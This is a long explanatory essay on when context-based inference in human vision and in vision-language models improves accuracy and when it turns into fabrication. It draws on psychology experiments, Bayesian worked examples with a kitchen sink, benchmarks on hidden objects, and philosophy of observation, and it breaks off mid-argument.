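# When AI should infer from context in reading images, and when inference becomes fabrication

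## Why seeing requires guessing, in people and in models

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about what a camera recorded. The answers often include details that the image alone doesn't establish. If only the roof of a car shows above a hedge, a model that reports a car is relying on general knowledge of cars, and the report is probably right. In other cases, the answer includes an object that is nowhere in the picture. Human vision also constantly goes beyond its input, and psychologists have been studying how since the nineteenth century. Research on both people and models bears on when filling a gap with what one expects makes an account of an image more accurate, and when it presents invention as observation.

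Some filling of gaps is unavoidable, because different scenes can produce the same image. A simple camera maps a point at sideways distance X, height Y and depth Z to the image position (fX/Z, fY/Z), where f is the camera's focal length. Multiplying X, Y and Z by ten leaves this position unchanged, so a 40-centimetre model car one metre away makes the same picture as a four-metre car ten metres away. Brightness is similarly ambiguous. For a matt surface, it depends on the illumination multiplied by the share of light that the surface reflects, so a surface that reflects 60% under 100 units of light matches one that reflects 30% under 200. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a dark area in an image, which may be a shadow, a hole, dark hair or clothes. The image also contains no measurement of anything behind an opaque object or outside the frame.

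A sharper camera does not help with any of this. Working out the scene from the picture requires assumptions, for instance that cars are usually about four metres long, or that a fence post continues behind a bush that partly covers it.

Probability theory gives these assumptions a definite place. A prior is what a perceiver or model expects before weighing the evidence in the present image. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the image evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem combines them:

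odds after seeing the image = likelihood ratio × odds before seeing it

The Necker cube is a line drawing of a wire-frame cube that fits two solid cubes, one seen from above and one from below. Both would produce exactly the same lines, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and looking at the drawing does not change the odds between them. People still mostly see the cube from above, a bias that Safavi, Rolland and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual multistability*, class as a prior that may be hard-wired. The bias is weaker in people with schizophrenia or autism, which suggests that perceivers can differ in how much they rely on the same expectation. What people see also switches from time to time, although the drawing stays the same. One family of models described in the paper explains the switches by treating each percept as a random sample from the interpretations that remain possible.

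### Helmholtz's unconscious inference

Around 1030, Ibn al-Haytham worked out a version of the idea that seeing involves inference. The modern term, "unconscious inference", comes from the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who proposed in 1867 that visual impressions result from fast, involuntary conclusions about what must be out there. The viewer never experiences them as conclusions. One of his examples was the sunset. People see the sun go down even though they know that the horizon is moving and the sun is not.

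Many psychologists rejected the phrase "unconscious inference" as a contradiction because they considered inference conscious by definition. Helmholtz had already allowed that the mental process might differ from ordinary reasoning, and insisted only that its results were equivalent to those of a conclusion. Present-day accounts keep this claim and add the timing of the process. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Unconscious Inference* describes vision as first measuring local features such as orientation and colour, then rapidly finding the best explanation for those measurements, all within about a third of a second and before awareness. We can consciously inspect the finished scene but cannot alter how vision built it, which is why an illusion persists even after we understand it.

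People are more aware of some of this filling in than the rest. Each eye has a blind spot, a patch of retina without receptors. When one eye is closed, the brain fills the other eye's blind spot with the surrounding pattern, and the viewer doesn't notice. A cat behind a picket fence also looks like a whole cat rather than a row of slices, but the viewer knows that the slats hide parts of it.

### Predictive processing and its standing

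Predictive processing, the most ambitious descendant of Helmholtz's idea, is a family of theories in which the brain continually predicts its own sensory input. *Evaluating the neurophysiological evidence for predictive processing as a model of perception* (Walsh, McGovern and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard version. In this version, higher areas of the brain hold a working hypothesis about the scene, such as that a cup stands on the table. They use it to predict the activity that lower areas should show, and send that prediction down. The lower areas cancel whatever matches and send up only the mismatch, called prediction error. The higher areas then revise the hypothesis, and the cycle repeats until little error remains. In older feedforward theories, the upward signals describe the edges and objects themselves, and the downward signals only adjust the processing.

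Errors do not all deserve the same response, since a mismatch may come from a bad prediction or from a bad view. The theory handles this with precision, meaning estimated reliability. For a single quantity with bell-shaped uncertainty the rule is short:

new estimate = prediction + w × (measurement − prediction)

Here w is the precision of the measurement divided by the combined precision of measurement and prediction. Suppose a viewer expects an edge at 90 degrees and the eye measures 80. If both are equally reliable, w is one half and the estimate is 85. In fog, the measurement might be only a quarter as reliable as the prediction, so w falls to one fifth and the same discrepancy moves the estimate only to 88.

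The evidence that neurons work as the theory describes is mixed. Walsh and colleagues reviewed the theory's four main claims in 2020, found uneven support for each, and noted that clear-cut counterevidence had yet to appear. Some of the experiments they describe are suggestive. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs create the impression of a triangle that nobody has drawn. Brain scans showed extra activity at the triangle's location in the deep layers of the primary visual cortex, where predictions should appear if the theory is right. In another experiment, people looked at two-tone pictures that seemed meaningless until they had seen the full greyscale versions. Afterwards, their early visual cortex responded to the two-tone pictures more as it did to the full ones. Both results show that interpretation affects early vision, but they don't establish that the brain subtracts predictions and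 passes on the remainder. Feedforward theories with some feedback can accommodate much of this evidence.

Newer experiments give the theory less support. Much of the older evidence came from responses to a break in repetition, such as the last tone in the sequence xxxY. But neurons that have adapted to x will still respond strongly to Y without having predicted anything, and Gabhart, Xiong and Bastos (2025), in *Predictive coding*, argue that such responses need not imply a predictive code. A better test first makes xxxY the familiar pattern and then plays xxxX, so that the last tone is unexpected even though it is a repetition. *Hierarchical substrates of prediction in visual cortical spiking* (2025) reports a visual test of this type in mice and monkeys. Only higher areas responded to the unexpected repetitions, not early sensory cortex. The study also found no sign of subtraction, and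 more than half of all neurons responded most to local changes that were predictable. Westerberg and Roelfsema (2025), in *Hierarchical interactions between sensory cortices defy predictive coding*, conclude from a wider review that other theories of feedback better fit the known interactions between areas.

Researchers have not agreed on whether the theory of predictive processing is correct. In *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing*, Aizenbud, Audette and colleagues, a group of more than fifty researchers, propose shared experiments because the circuits that would generate predictions and compute errors are still uncertain. In *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature*, Nejat, Maier and colleagues (2026) had ten language models rate 31 papers for agreement with the theory. The average rating was positive, with the weakest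 agreement on the claim that error signals occur throughout the brain. That average is weak evidence for the theory because the collection included its founding papers, which naturally agree with it.

Another objection to predictive processing seems fair, and experiments cannot answer it. Miłkowski and Litwin (2022), in *Testable or bust*, argue that the theory can fit any finding, including impossible ones. Their example is a female cricket walking towards a male's chirp. On the ordinary view, nerve signals carry the position of the sound upwards. A defender of predictive processing can rename those signals "errors" and the downward ones "predictions" without changing anything observable. Miłkowski and Litwin conclude that predictive processing is a modelling framework and not yet a unifying theory. Samara (2026), in *Predict this*, finds the same problem in anxiety research, where one result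 can count as proof of rigid expectations or of weak bodily signals. Samara asks researchers to commit in advance to what is predicted, what would count as error, and which rival explanation the study could rule out.

Little of this affects the argument that seeing requires guessing, because that argument depends on the geometry of projection and Bayes' theorem. It would hold even if every prediction neuron had been misidentified.

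### How a vision-language model turns a picture into text

Software first resizes the picture and cuts it into small squares called patches. A picture 336 pixels on a side, cut into squares of 14 pixels, yields 24 × 24 = 576 patches. A neural network called the image encoder turns each patch into a long list of numbers. Its layers mix information between patches, so the numbers for a patch showing white enamel come to depend on the tap and tiles around it. Another component usually converts the lists into image tokens, which have the same format as the text tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model takes in. Some designs merge neighbouring patches to save computation, and some feed the image into the language model by a separate route.

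The language decoder does the writing. It takes the image tokens together with the user's question and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one in the answer. The system picks one, adds it to the text so far, and runs the decoder again, until the answer is complete. In symbols, with each y standing for one token:

P(answer | image, question) = P(y₁ | image, question) × P(y₂ | y₁, image, question) × …

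Every token thus depends on the image, the question and the words already written, but the formula doesn't set how much the image must contribute. If the question and the earlier words already make "sink" very probable, the decoder can produce it with almost no information from the image.

Expectations can enter at several points. Developers commonly train the encoder on pictures paired with captions, and it learns whatever regularities help to match the two. As a result, it may represent a blurred white patch below a tap much as it represents a clearly visible basin. Resizing the image can also remove the detail that would have distinguished them. The decoder adds its own expectations because it has usually learned from an enormous quantity of text before it processes any image. The word "sink" is a likely continuation of "The kitchen has a cooker, a fridge and a" even without a photograph,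 and it becomes more likely if the answer has already mentioned someone washing up. The user can supply an expectation too. The question "What colour is the sink?" implies that there is a sink, and the easiest reply is to name a colour.

Vision-language models resemble predictive processing less than the shared word "prediction" suggests. In the usual design, no stage sends back an expected image to be compared with the pixels. The encoder processes the image once, and if the decoder then writes "sink" where the photograph shows bare worktop, there is no automatic error signal. Some recent systems can crop or enlarge part of an image and encode it again, which provides new evidence but still doesn't compare an expected image with the pixels. Errors do drive training, and Miłkowski and Litwin point out that the broadest definition of predictive coding covers every system that learns by gradient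 descent, the standard method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors. That definition includes vision-language models and nearly everything else in machine learning.

### Three photographs of a kitchen

Suppose a user gives a model three versions of a photograph of a kitchen and asks what is in each one. The cupboards, cooker and tiles are the same in all three.

- (a) A person stands at the worktop and hides half of the sink. The tap and one side of the basin are visible.
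- (b) The place where a sink would be lies outside the frame.
- (c) That place is in plain view and holds only unbroken worktop.

Each time the model's answer includes the sentence "There is a sink."

The surroundings give equal reason to expect a sink in all three versions, since most kitchens have one. But (a) shows part of a sink, (b) doesn't show the place where a sink would be, and (c) clearly shows an unbroken surface there. A user who reads only the statement can't tell which version it describes. Someone who insists on visible evidence might accept the statement only in (a), though even there half of the sink is a guess. Someone who cares only whether the statement is true might also accept it in (b), if the photographer would have captured a sink by stepping back.

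## When context makes perception more accurate

Suppose that four out of five kitchens like the one in the three photographs have a sink in the usual place. The prior odds that this kitchen has a sink there are then 4 to 1, or 80%, since odds of k to 1 equal a probability of k/(k + 1). Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which differs for each photograph.

In (a) the tap and one side of the basin are visible. Suppose that such a view is three times as probable with a sink as without one. That is a cautious figure, since a sharp view of a basin's edge would deserve much more. In (b) the frame stops short of the place, so the picture is equally probable either way and the ratio is 1. In (c) the camera has a clear view of unbroken worktop, which is very hard to square with a sink unless someone has laid a fitted board over it. Suppose the ratio is 1/200. Then:

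- (a) 3 × 4 = 12, so the odds are 12 to 1, or 92%.
- (b) 1 × 4 = 4, so the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%.
- (c) 1/200 × 4 = 1/50, so the odds are 1 to 50, or about 2%.

An observer who ignored the rest of the kitchen and started from even odds would reach only 75% in (a) and 50% in (b). Knowing about kitchens improves the answer in both cases.

In (c) the same knowledge does almost no damage if the model weighs the evidence of the worktop correctly, because it will then not report a sink. If it treats the ratio as 1/2 instead of 1/200, it arrives at odds of 2 to 1 for a sink, or 67%, and reports one. The model's expectation is the same as before and still reasonable, but it has given the image too little weight.

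One might defend the model by saying that practically every kitchen has a sink. But even a prior of 99 to 1, combined with the correct ratio, gives only 33%. The prior would have to exceed 200 to 1 before a sink became the better bet. A strong prior does leave less room for error, though, and a small extension of Bayes' rule shows how much:

odds after = (likelihood ratio)^w × odds before

Here w is the weight the observer gives the image, with 1 meaning full weight. Treating 1/200 as 1/2 amounts to a w of about 0.13. With a prior of 4 to 1, a model wrongly favours the sink only when w is below 0.26, which means discarding about three quarters of the evidence. With a prior of 99 to 1, it does so whenever w is below 0.87.

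### Objects in fitting and unfitting scenes

In 1975 Stephen Palmer tested whether people benefit from context in this way. He showed students a line drawing of a scene, such as a kitchen, and then briefly showed them a drawing of one object to identify. The object either belonged in the scene (a loaf of bread), only looked like something that belonged (a mailbox shaped like a loaf), or did neither (a drum). Students also identified objects without seeing a scene first. Palmer kept the results of 64 students, all of whom took part in every condition. According to a teaching summary by ShortCutsTV (2017), they answered correctly 83% of the time when the object belonged in the scene, 63% when they saw no scene, 49% when the object neither belonged nor looked like it did, and 40% when it only looked like it belonged.

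The condition without a scene lets us measure the gain and the loss separately. Compared with that condition, a fitting scene raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, while an unfitting one lowered it by 14, or by 23 if the object resembled something expected. The mailbox result is also what we would expect from Bayes' rule, since a brief glimpse of a loaf-shaped object does little to rule out a loaf.

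In *Scene Perception*, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) tested 96 students on objects shown within scenes. Each student read the name of a target, such as "fire hydrant", and then saw a drawing of a scene for 150 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes to a second spot. A dot then marked one position, and the student said whether the target had been there. Some objects were in their normal places. Others broke one or more of five ordinary relations between an object and its setting by floating in the air, letting the background show through, appearing in an unlikely scene, sitting in the wrong part of a likely one, or being the wrong size.

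Students missed 24.9% of the targets in normal settings and 45.0% of those that broke a relation. Sensitivity fell too. The usual measure, d′, compares how often people say yes when the target is there (hits) with how often they say yes when it isn't (false alarms):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell the two cases apart, however willing they are to say yes. It dropped from 1.62 with no broken relations to 1.14 with one, 0.78 with two and 0.54 with three. Objects of the wrong size were especially hard to detect, while letting the background show through an object cost nothing.

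The students had more trouble detecting a sofa floating in a street, but the sofa did not make a normally placed hydrant in the same street any harder to detect. They had evidently grasped what sort of scene it was. The main comparison has no condition without a scene, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from a normal setting helping and how much from an odd one interfering. Biederman and colleagues mention a separate experiment that included such a condition and found interference but only slight help. Palmer found a larger benefit, but his students saw the scene in advance and had time to form an expectation.

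### How much of the benefit is guessing

A student who glimpsed nothing useful could still do well in these experiments by naming something that belongs in a kitchen. There are signs of such guessing in Biederman and colleagues' data, where students were more likely to report an absent frying pan in a kitchen than an absent truck.

Hollingworth and Henderson objected to how the 1982 study calculated d′. According to *Reciprocal semantic predictions drive categorization of scene contexts and objects*, the study pooled the false alarms for likely and unlikely targets, although people make more of them for likely ones. To use invented figures, suppose that viewers score 80% hits and 30% false alarms for objects that fit, and 60% hits and 13% false alarms for objects that don't. Calculated separately, d′ is about 1.4 in both cases, so viewers see both kinds of object equally well but say yes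 more readily to those that fit. If a researcher instead uses the average false-alarm rate, 21.5%, for both, d′ becomes 1.6 for fitting objects and 1.0 for the others, which wrongly suggests that viewers see fitting objects better.

Hollingworth and Henderson reran the experiment with separate false-alarm rates, and ran another version in which viewers chose between two objects. They argue that scenes affect only how viewers select a response, not how they recognise an object. De Graef, Christiaens and d'Ydewalle also argue that the benefit may arise after perception.

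Researchers have since looked for tests that guessing distorts less. Many now ask people to type an object's name after a brief look, according to *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*. This removes the temptation to say yes, but someone who saw only a pale oblong on a kitchen worktop can still guess "loaf". The five experiments in *Reciprocal semantic predictions* still found an advantage for matching scenes and objects, even when viewers saw the two separately.

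The results of studies using degraded pictures are harder to explain as guessing. Researchers blur or pixelate an object until few people can recognise it alone, then put it back in its scene, where it becomes easy to recognise. *The Neural Basis of Visual Search in Scene Context* describes brain recordings from this task in which, from around 300 milliseconds, the response to a degraded object in its scene came to resemble the response to a clear picture of the same object. *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* points out that adding together the separate responses to the scene and to the degraded object does not account for the effect. So context seems to change how the visual system represents an object, at least when the object itself is hard to make out. These findings don't make the 1982 calculation valid, and some of the benefit in the older experiments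 was probably guessing.

This kind of guessing is not a defect if the only goal is a correct answer. Under Bayes' rule, an observer in a kitchen should be more ready to report a frying pan than a truck, because frying pans are more common there. The calculation is the same whether the prior enters in the visual cortex or when the observer chooses a word, but the difference matters a good deal to anyone who treats the answer as a record of what the observer saw.

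To keep students in the 1982 experiment from guessing the answer from plausibility, Biederman and colleagues used an unlikely target on 30% of the trials where the right answer was yes and on 30% of those where it was no. The fit between target and scene therefore gave no clue to the answer. The students still relied on that fit, as they would in a real kitchen.

### What a single object implies about its surroundings

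People can also infer a scene from a single object. In *Disentangling diagnostic object properties for human scene categorization*, Wiesmann and Võ (2023) cut single objects out of 240 black-and-white photographs and placed each on a plain grey background. The 64 participants they analysed saw each object for one second, judged whether it came from an indoor or an outdoor scene, and then chose among eight scene categories of that type. They were right about indoor or outdoor 96.6% of the time, and they picked the exact category out of sixteen 73.3% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance.

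Two properties of an object best explained success. Frequency is P(object | scene), such as the share of kitchens that contain a stove. Specificity is P(scene | object), such as the share of places with a stove that are kitchens. The two can differ widely. Michelle Greene's *Statistics of high-level scene context* gives the example of chairs, which are common in dining rooms but are weak evidence of one because bedrooms and offices have them too. A toilet, however, is strong evidence of a bathroom. The kitchen prior of 4 to 1 is a frequency, and an observer who mistook it for a specificity would make bad inferences, such as treating a wall as strong evidence of a kitchen because nearly every kitchen has one.

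Wiesmann and Võ also found that people's own ratings of frequency and specificity predicted their answers better than statistics from databases of labelled photographs did. The participants' priors came from their beliefs about the world, which differed from the counts in those databases.

### What vision-language models infer from one object

*Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026) ran a similar test on two models, LLaVA 1.5-13B and the newer InternVL3.5-14B. The test used 2,392 object-scene pairs from 1,004 photographs in eight scene categories, such as kitchen, bathroom and forest. Each model saw the full photograph in one condition and only the object, on a grey background, in the other.

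| Task | LLaVA, full scene | LLaVA, object only | InternVL, full scene | InternVL, object only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scene (chance 12.5%) | 96.2% | 58.6% | 97.0% | 53.4% |
| Name the object (chance 12.5%) | 62% | 71% | 91% | 76% |

Both models could infer a good deal about a scene from a single object. Many of their wrong answers were also sensible. When Vilas and colleagues accepted any scene in which the object sometimes appears, accuracy with the object alone rose to about 85% for both models. Objects that were frequent in a scene and specific to it helped the models most, as they do people.

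When the models misidentified the object, LLaVA still chose the right scene 41.8% of the time and InternVL 31.0%. LLaVA's object and scene answers were compatible in only 62% of trials, compared with 84% for InternVL. Some of what looks like reasoning from an identified object is therefore a looser association between image patches and a type of place.

When the models had to name the object, showing the rest of the scene raised InternVL's accuracy by 15 points and lowered LLaVA's by 9. InternVL's gain could reflect guessing from the scene rather than better perception, a doubt similar to the one in the dispute over the human experiments. Each question offered eight objects, and every wrong option was typical of one of the seven other scenes, so a model that recognised a kitchen could pick the kitchen object without examining it. LLaVA also recognised the scene almost perfectly but still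 did worse with the background present, so knowing the context evidently doesn't guarantee using it well.

InternVL's language model also held associations between objects and scenes that the full system did not fully use when given an image. When Vilas and colleagues gave the language model only an object's name, it chose a plausible scene 94% of the time. The full system, shown the object instead, did so 85% of the time.

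### Partly hidden objects

Context is most useful in practice when something blocks the view. *LanP* (Wu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models have enough general knowledge to help when the image is poor, whereas testers have generally worried that this knowledge will override the image. In each of the benchmark's 170 photographs, the object in question is blurred, obscured by rain or darkness, tiny, or partly behind something else. Each photograph comes with two questions, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. A model gets credit for a photograph only if it answers both correctly, so always answering yes scores zero and guessing at random scores about 25%.

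Most of the 25 models handled blur and bad weather. The 40 photographs of partly hidden objects were much harder, and 15 models got fewer than half of them right. GPT-4o did best at 77.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 45%. One small model, Mini-InternVL-Chat-2B, scored 88% on objects obscured by weather or darkness and 20% on partly hidden ones. In a typical hard case, one horse stands almost entirely behind another. A viewer who counts the legs and knows that a horse has four can work out that there are two horses.

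Wu and colleagues conclude that the models' language priors, meaning what they have learned from text, are too weak. The results show models failing where context would have helped, but they don't establish why. Many of the questions about hidden objects asked for a number, while the others mostly asked whether something was present, and counting is hard for other reasons. A model may have learned that horses have four legs and still fail because it can't resolve six thin legs in a small picture. Within a family, models with larger language components generally did better, which is consistent with weak priors, but a larger component may also improve other abilities.

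All 25 models date from 2023 or 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. More recent work suggests that models still had trouble with hidden objects in 2026. *SceneFunRI* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could mark the position of a hidden object, given the visible surroundings and a task that required the object. The strongest model tested on the 855 cases, Gemini 3 Flash, scored only 15.20 on an accuracy measure called CAcc@75. This task demands more than the kitchen question, since one can be confident that a room has a sink without knowing exactly where it is. Models newer than Gemini 3 Flash are now in use.

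Perez and Fusco (2026), in *From Street View Imagery to Street Quality Indicators*, cite two 2025 benchmarks in which models used contextual patterns but did worse than people. In one, models count objects behind an obstruction. The other covers five kinds of task with blocked views.

Research on completing images offers a cleaner comparison because it tests the same recogniser with and without a filled-in guess. *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026) reports results for CLIP, a network that matches pictures to labels, on everyday objects with parts missing. CLIP identified 34.0% of them from the visible part alone and 44.7% after an existing program painted in the missing part. For objects that an obstruction had split into separate pieces, the figure rose from 21.1% to 34.5%. The painted pixels contain no new information about the scene, so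 the improvement must come from what the program had learned about how such objects usually look. A method that also used a multimodal language model's general knowledge did better still.

### Conditions for a helpful prior

A prior makes answers more accurate when it fits the images the system will process, the image alone doesn't settle the answer, and the system still gives full weight to any evidence in the image.

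In the kitchen example, the prior would be wrong if a building firm used the model on photographs of half-finished renovations, where only one kitchen in five has its sink installed. The correct prior odds of a sink would be 1 to 4, but the model would still use the 4 to 1 it learned from ordinary homes.

| Photograph | Likelihood ratio | Model's probability of a sink | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
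| (a) Half of the sink's place is visible | 3 | 92% | 43% |
| (b) The place is outside the frame | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| (c) Unbroken worktop | 1/200 | 2% | 0.1% |

In a thousand photographs like (b), a model that reports a sink every time would now be wrong 800 times, compared with 200 in ordinary homes. Even in (a), where the model has some evidence and weighs it correctly, a sink is less likely than not. Only the answer for (c) is unaffected. In general, the mistaken prior changes the answer when the likelihood ratio is between 1/4 and 4. Outside that range, the evidence in the image is strong enough that both priors lead to the same answer.

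Palmer's results allow a rough estimate of how often context has to be right for people to gain from it. If a share p of the objects fit their scenes and the rest are like the drum, average accuracy with context is 83p + 49(1 − p) per cent. This beats the 63% without context once p exceeds about 41%. If the misfits are lookalikes like the mailbox, p has to exceed about 53%. In ordinary surroundings p is surely higher than both thresholds, which gives people good reason to rely on context, but it may not be in a collection of images that somebody has picked for being unusual.

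Priors can also be wrong because they are based on too little data. In the database that Greene analysed, nearly a quarter of the labelled objects occurred only once. The calculated probability of the scene given one of these objects was therefore 100%, which a single occurrence can't justify. A system that learned from such counts would be far too confident when inferring a scene from a rare object.

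Perez and Fusco used vision-language models to assess 8,072 Street View images from the outskirts of Nice, recording features such as whether there was a pavement and how many entrances faced the street. They value these models because the models can use context to infer what an obstacle hides. Signs above a parked van or café tables beside it, for example, can indicate a shop that the camera missed. But the survey found that the features planners want were concentrated in compact developments and older suburbs, and were scarce on the residential hills. Applying expectations from the valley to hill roads would therefore add pavements behind parked cars where there are none. Perez and Fusco told the models to count partly hidden entrances only if there were enough visual cues, so that the count rests at least partly on evidence in the image.

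How much a prior can contribute depends on how much the image leaves undecided. With a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of a sink, a prior of 4 to 1 gives 99.98% and a prior of 1 to 4 gives 99.6%, so the choice between them hardly matters. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026), a benchmark for robots that must handle partly hidden objects, measures how much of an object is missing from view:

severity = (full area − visible area) / full area

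Severity ranges from 0, when the whole object is in view, to 1, when none of it is. As severity approaches 1, the object's own pixels provide less evidence, and the likelihood ratio generally moves towards 1. The answer then relies more on expectation, so its accuracy depends more on how well that expectation fits the scene. The visible area is an imperfect guide to how much evidence remains, because a visible tap may identify a sink better than a much larger piece of white enamel.

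To give the evidence its full weight, a model must also count the context only once. That may be difficult for a vision-language model, where expectations can enter through both the image encoder and the language decoder. Suppose the surrounding kitchen has already shifted the encoder's output towards "basin", and the decoder applies the kitchen prior again as if this were new evidence. The odds in (a) become 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 to 1, or 98%, and in (b) they become 16 to 1, or 94%. Both answers are still "sink", and in ordinary kitchens both will usually be right, so a test that counted only correct answers would miss the double counting and the excess confidence it causes. In (c), double counting raises the probability only from 2% to about 7%. A model would report a sink there only if it underweighted the image much more severely, which is the kind of failure researchers look for with edited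 pictures.

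## Where observation ends and inference begins

Inferring a sink beyond the frame in photograph (b) requires background knowledge, but so does recognizing the half-visible sink in (a), which depends on knowing what basins look like. Some philosophers of science go much further and argue that observation always depends on theory, in which case there may be no clean line between observation and inference.

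### The objection that all observation depends on theory

Hanson (1965), in *Patterns of Discovery*, imagines the astronomers Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe watching the dawn together. Kepler believes that the earth turns, and Tycho that the sun travels round it. The same light reaches both men, and both could draw the same bright disc above a horizon. Hanson argues that seeing is itself "theory-laden", and rejects the usual account that the two men see the same thing and interpret it differently. When people watch a Necker cube flip, they see a cube from above and then a cube from below, without first taking in a pattern of lines and then interpreting it. In the same way, Tycho sees the sun begin its journey and Kepler sees the horizon turn away from it.

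Hanson argues that seeing an object involves expecting it to behave in certain ways. Someone who sees an X-ray tube sees that it would smash if it fell on stone. People can give safer reports, such as "it is green in this light", but Hanson thinks these suit only an observer who doesn't yet know what they are looking at. A vision-language model that limited itself to such reports would describe a kitchen as pale patches with dark edges, which would be of little use to anyone.

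In *Observation Reconsidered*, Fodor (1984) grants that perception is a kind of inference but denies that it can draw on everything a person believes. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The textbook explanation is that vision treats the arrowheads as corners in depth and corrects for distance, which takes background knowledge. Yet people who have measured the lines still see them as unequal. Vision seems to have access to only some of what a person knows. If so, two scientists with rival theories can still observe the same result and use it to settle their dispute.

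Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, replied that an assumption doesn't become neutral because everybody shares it. If we are all born with the same theory built into our vision, the result is "universal dogmatism". Churchland also doubted that vision is closed to outside influence. People can learn to switch at will between seeing a duck and seeing a rabbit in the duck-rabbit drawing, and people who wear lenses that turn the world upside down adapt in about a week.

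In *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"* (1988), Fodor answered that viewers flip such figures by looking at a different spot, not by changing their beliefs. People can likewise raise their heart rate by touching their toes a hundred times, but that doesn't show that the heart responds to their wishes. Fodor allowed that long training might change perception, but said nobody knew how much. He thought the important question was whether vision is closed off enough from belief for people with different theories to agree on what they see.

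Churchland seems right that shared assumptions are still assumptions, and Fodor seems right that observation can settle disputes even when it relies on assumptions. Both points apply to a vision-language model of the usual design. Its image encoder never receives the user's question, so the question can't alter its output, but training has shaped all of that output.

### Whether knowledge changes seeing or only judgement

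Psychologists have tried to determine by experiment how much beliefs and desires affect what people see. Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported such effects, such as hills looking steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. They argue that none of these papers provides compelling evidence. They do not dispute Helmholtz's unconscious inference, which they regard as built into the visual system and therefore independent of what a person thinks.

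Firestone and Scholl based one of their tests on a mistake about the painter El Greco, whose figures are oddly elongated. Some people supposed that an eye defect had stretched his view of the world, but it would have stretched his view of the canvas too, and the two distortions would have cancelled out. Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to a report that a room looks darker to people who have been thinking about an unethical act. The original participants had rated the brightness with numbers. Firestone and Scholl had people choose a matching grey patch instead. If everything looked darker, the patches would have looked darker too, and the effect should have vanished. People still chose darker patches, so the effect must lie in their judgement and not in how the room looked.

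This is strong evidence about the brightness study and any similar effect that should distort the measuring scale as much as the thing measured. It can't show that knowledge never alters vision, and many researchers replied that knowledge does. Karl Friston, a leading proponent of predictive processing, was one of the many signatories of one reply, *Perception, As You Make It* (Vinson, Abney and colleagues, 2017). Others objected that vision can't be fully isolated because attention and the other senses affect it, or that perception and thought are too intertwined to separate in this way.

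Researchers can look inside a model to see where an interpretation enters. Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, showed LLaVA-1.6-7B a Necker cube and asked what was in the image. None of its 40 answers specified which way the cube faced. When asked whether the cube was seen from above or below, the model did choose, and its answers split almost evenly. It behaved similarly with ten ambiguous pictures in all, leaving them unresolved until it was asked to choose. The encoder's output was the same for both questions, so the choice must have come from the language side.

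Agate also reports that features for both interpretations were active in the encoder's output for 50 of 69 ambiguous pictures. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a picture counted as activating the rabbit features if it exceeded the median level among pictures of ducks alone, a test that up to half of ordinary duck pictures would pass. The result for the duck-rabbit is firmer, since all 12 versions activated both sets of features. The study covers only one model, but it shows that a confident answer of "from below" can depend more on the wording of a question than on anything in the picture.

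### Siegel on beliefs that supply their own evidence

Suppose that Jill believes, for no good reason, that Jack is angry with her. Her belief makes his neutral face look angry, and she takes that look as further evidence. In *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification* (2011), Susanna Siegel compares this to a gossip circle. Jill tells Jack a rumour, Jack forgets where he heard it, and he later tells it to Jill. Jill has learned little or nothing, but it seems to her that a second person has confirmed the story.

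Siegel argues against dogmatism, the view that if something looks a certain way and there is no reason for doubt, this alone justifies believing that it is so. One hypothetical counterexample is enough to challenge that view, so the argument still applies even if Firestone and Scholl are right and no actual belief changes how a face looks.

Siegel does not object to every influence of knowledge on vision. An X-ray looks different to a radiologist, who gets more information from it than a novice does. The radiologist's case differs from Jill's in the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an appearance if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Scans with a tumour look different to the radiologist from scans without one, so the look of a scan is good evidence. If Jill's belief makes Jack look angry whatever his mood, his looking angry is equally probable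 whether he is angry or calm, so the ratio is 1 and she learns nothing from how he looks. If angry faces always look angry to her and calm ones do so half the time, the ratio is 2, and she learns a little.

That way of putting it makes unreliability the problem. The philosophers Jack Lyons and Harman Ghijsen have developed this explanation, and Siegel acknowledges it as a rival in *2. (Ir)rational perception*. Siegel's own view, summarised in *1. An epistemic puzzle*, is that an experience can itself be irrational if an irrational fear or belief produced it. According to *Experience and Epistemic Structure*, which questions this view, Siegel holds that such an experience gives less support from the start, rather than full support that other considerations then defeat.

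The choice between these explanations matters for the kitchen example. It is rational for a model to expect a sink in four out of five kitchens, since that is how often there is one, so Siegel's charge of irrationality doesn't apply. The gossip circle objection still applies, because even a well-founded expectation adds no evidence when the model treats it as something it saw.

### Hiding the pixels

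Even if all seeing uses general knowledge, observation can be distinguished from inference by how much a claim depends on the present image. One way to measure this is to cover the pixels that would show what the claim describes, leave the rest of the image unchanged, and check whether the model still makes the claim. If it does, the surroundings and general knowledge were enough to produce the claim; if not, the claim depended on the covered pixels.

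The change in the odds gives a finer measure than the change in the answer. Let x be the pixels where the sink would show and c everything else, including general knowledge. Bayes' rule gives:

odds(sink | x, c) = [P(x | sink, c) / P(x | no sink, c)] × odds(sink | c)

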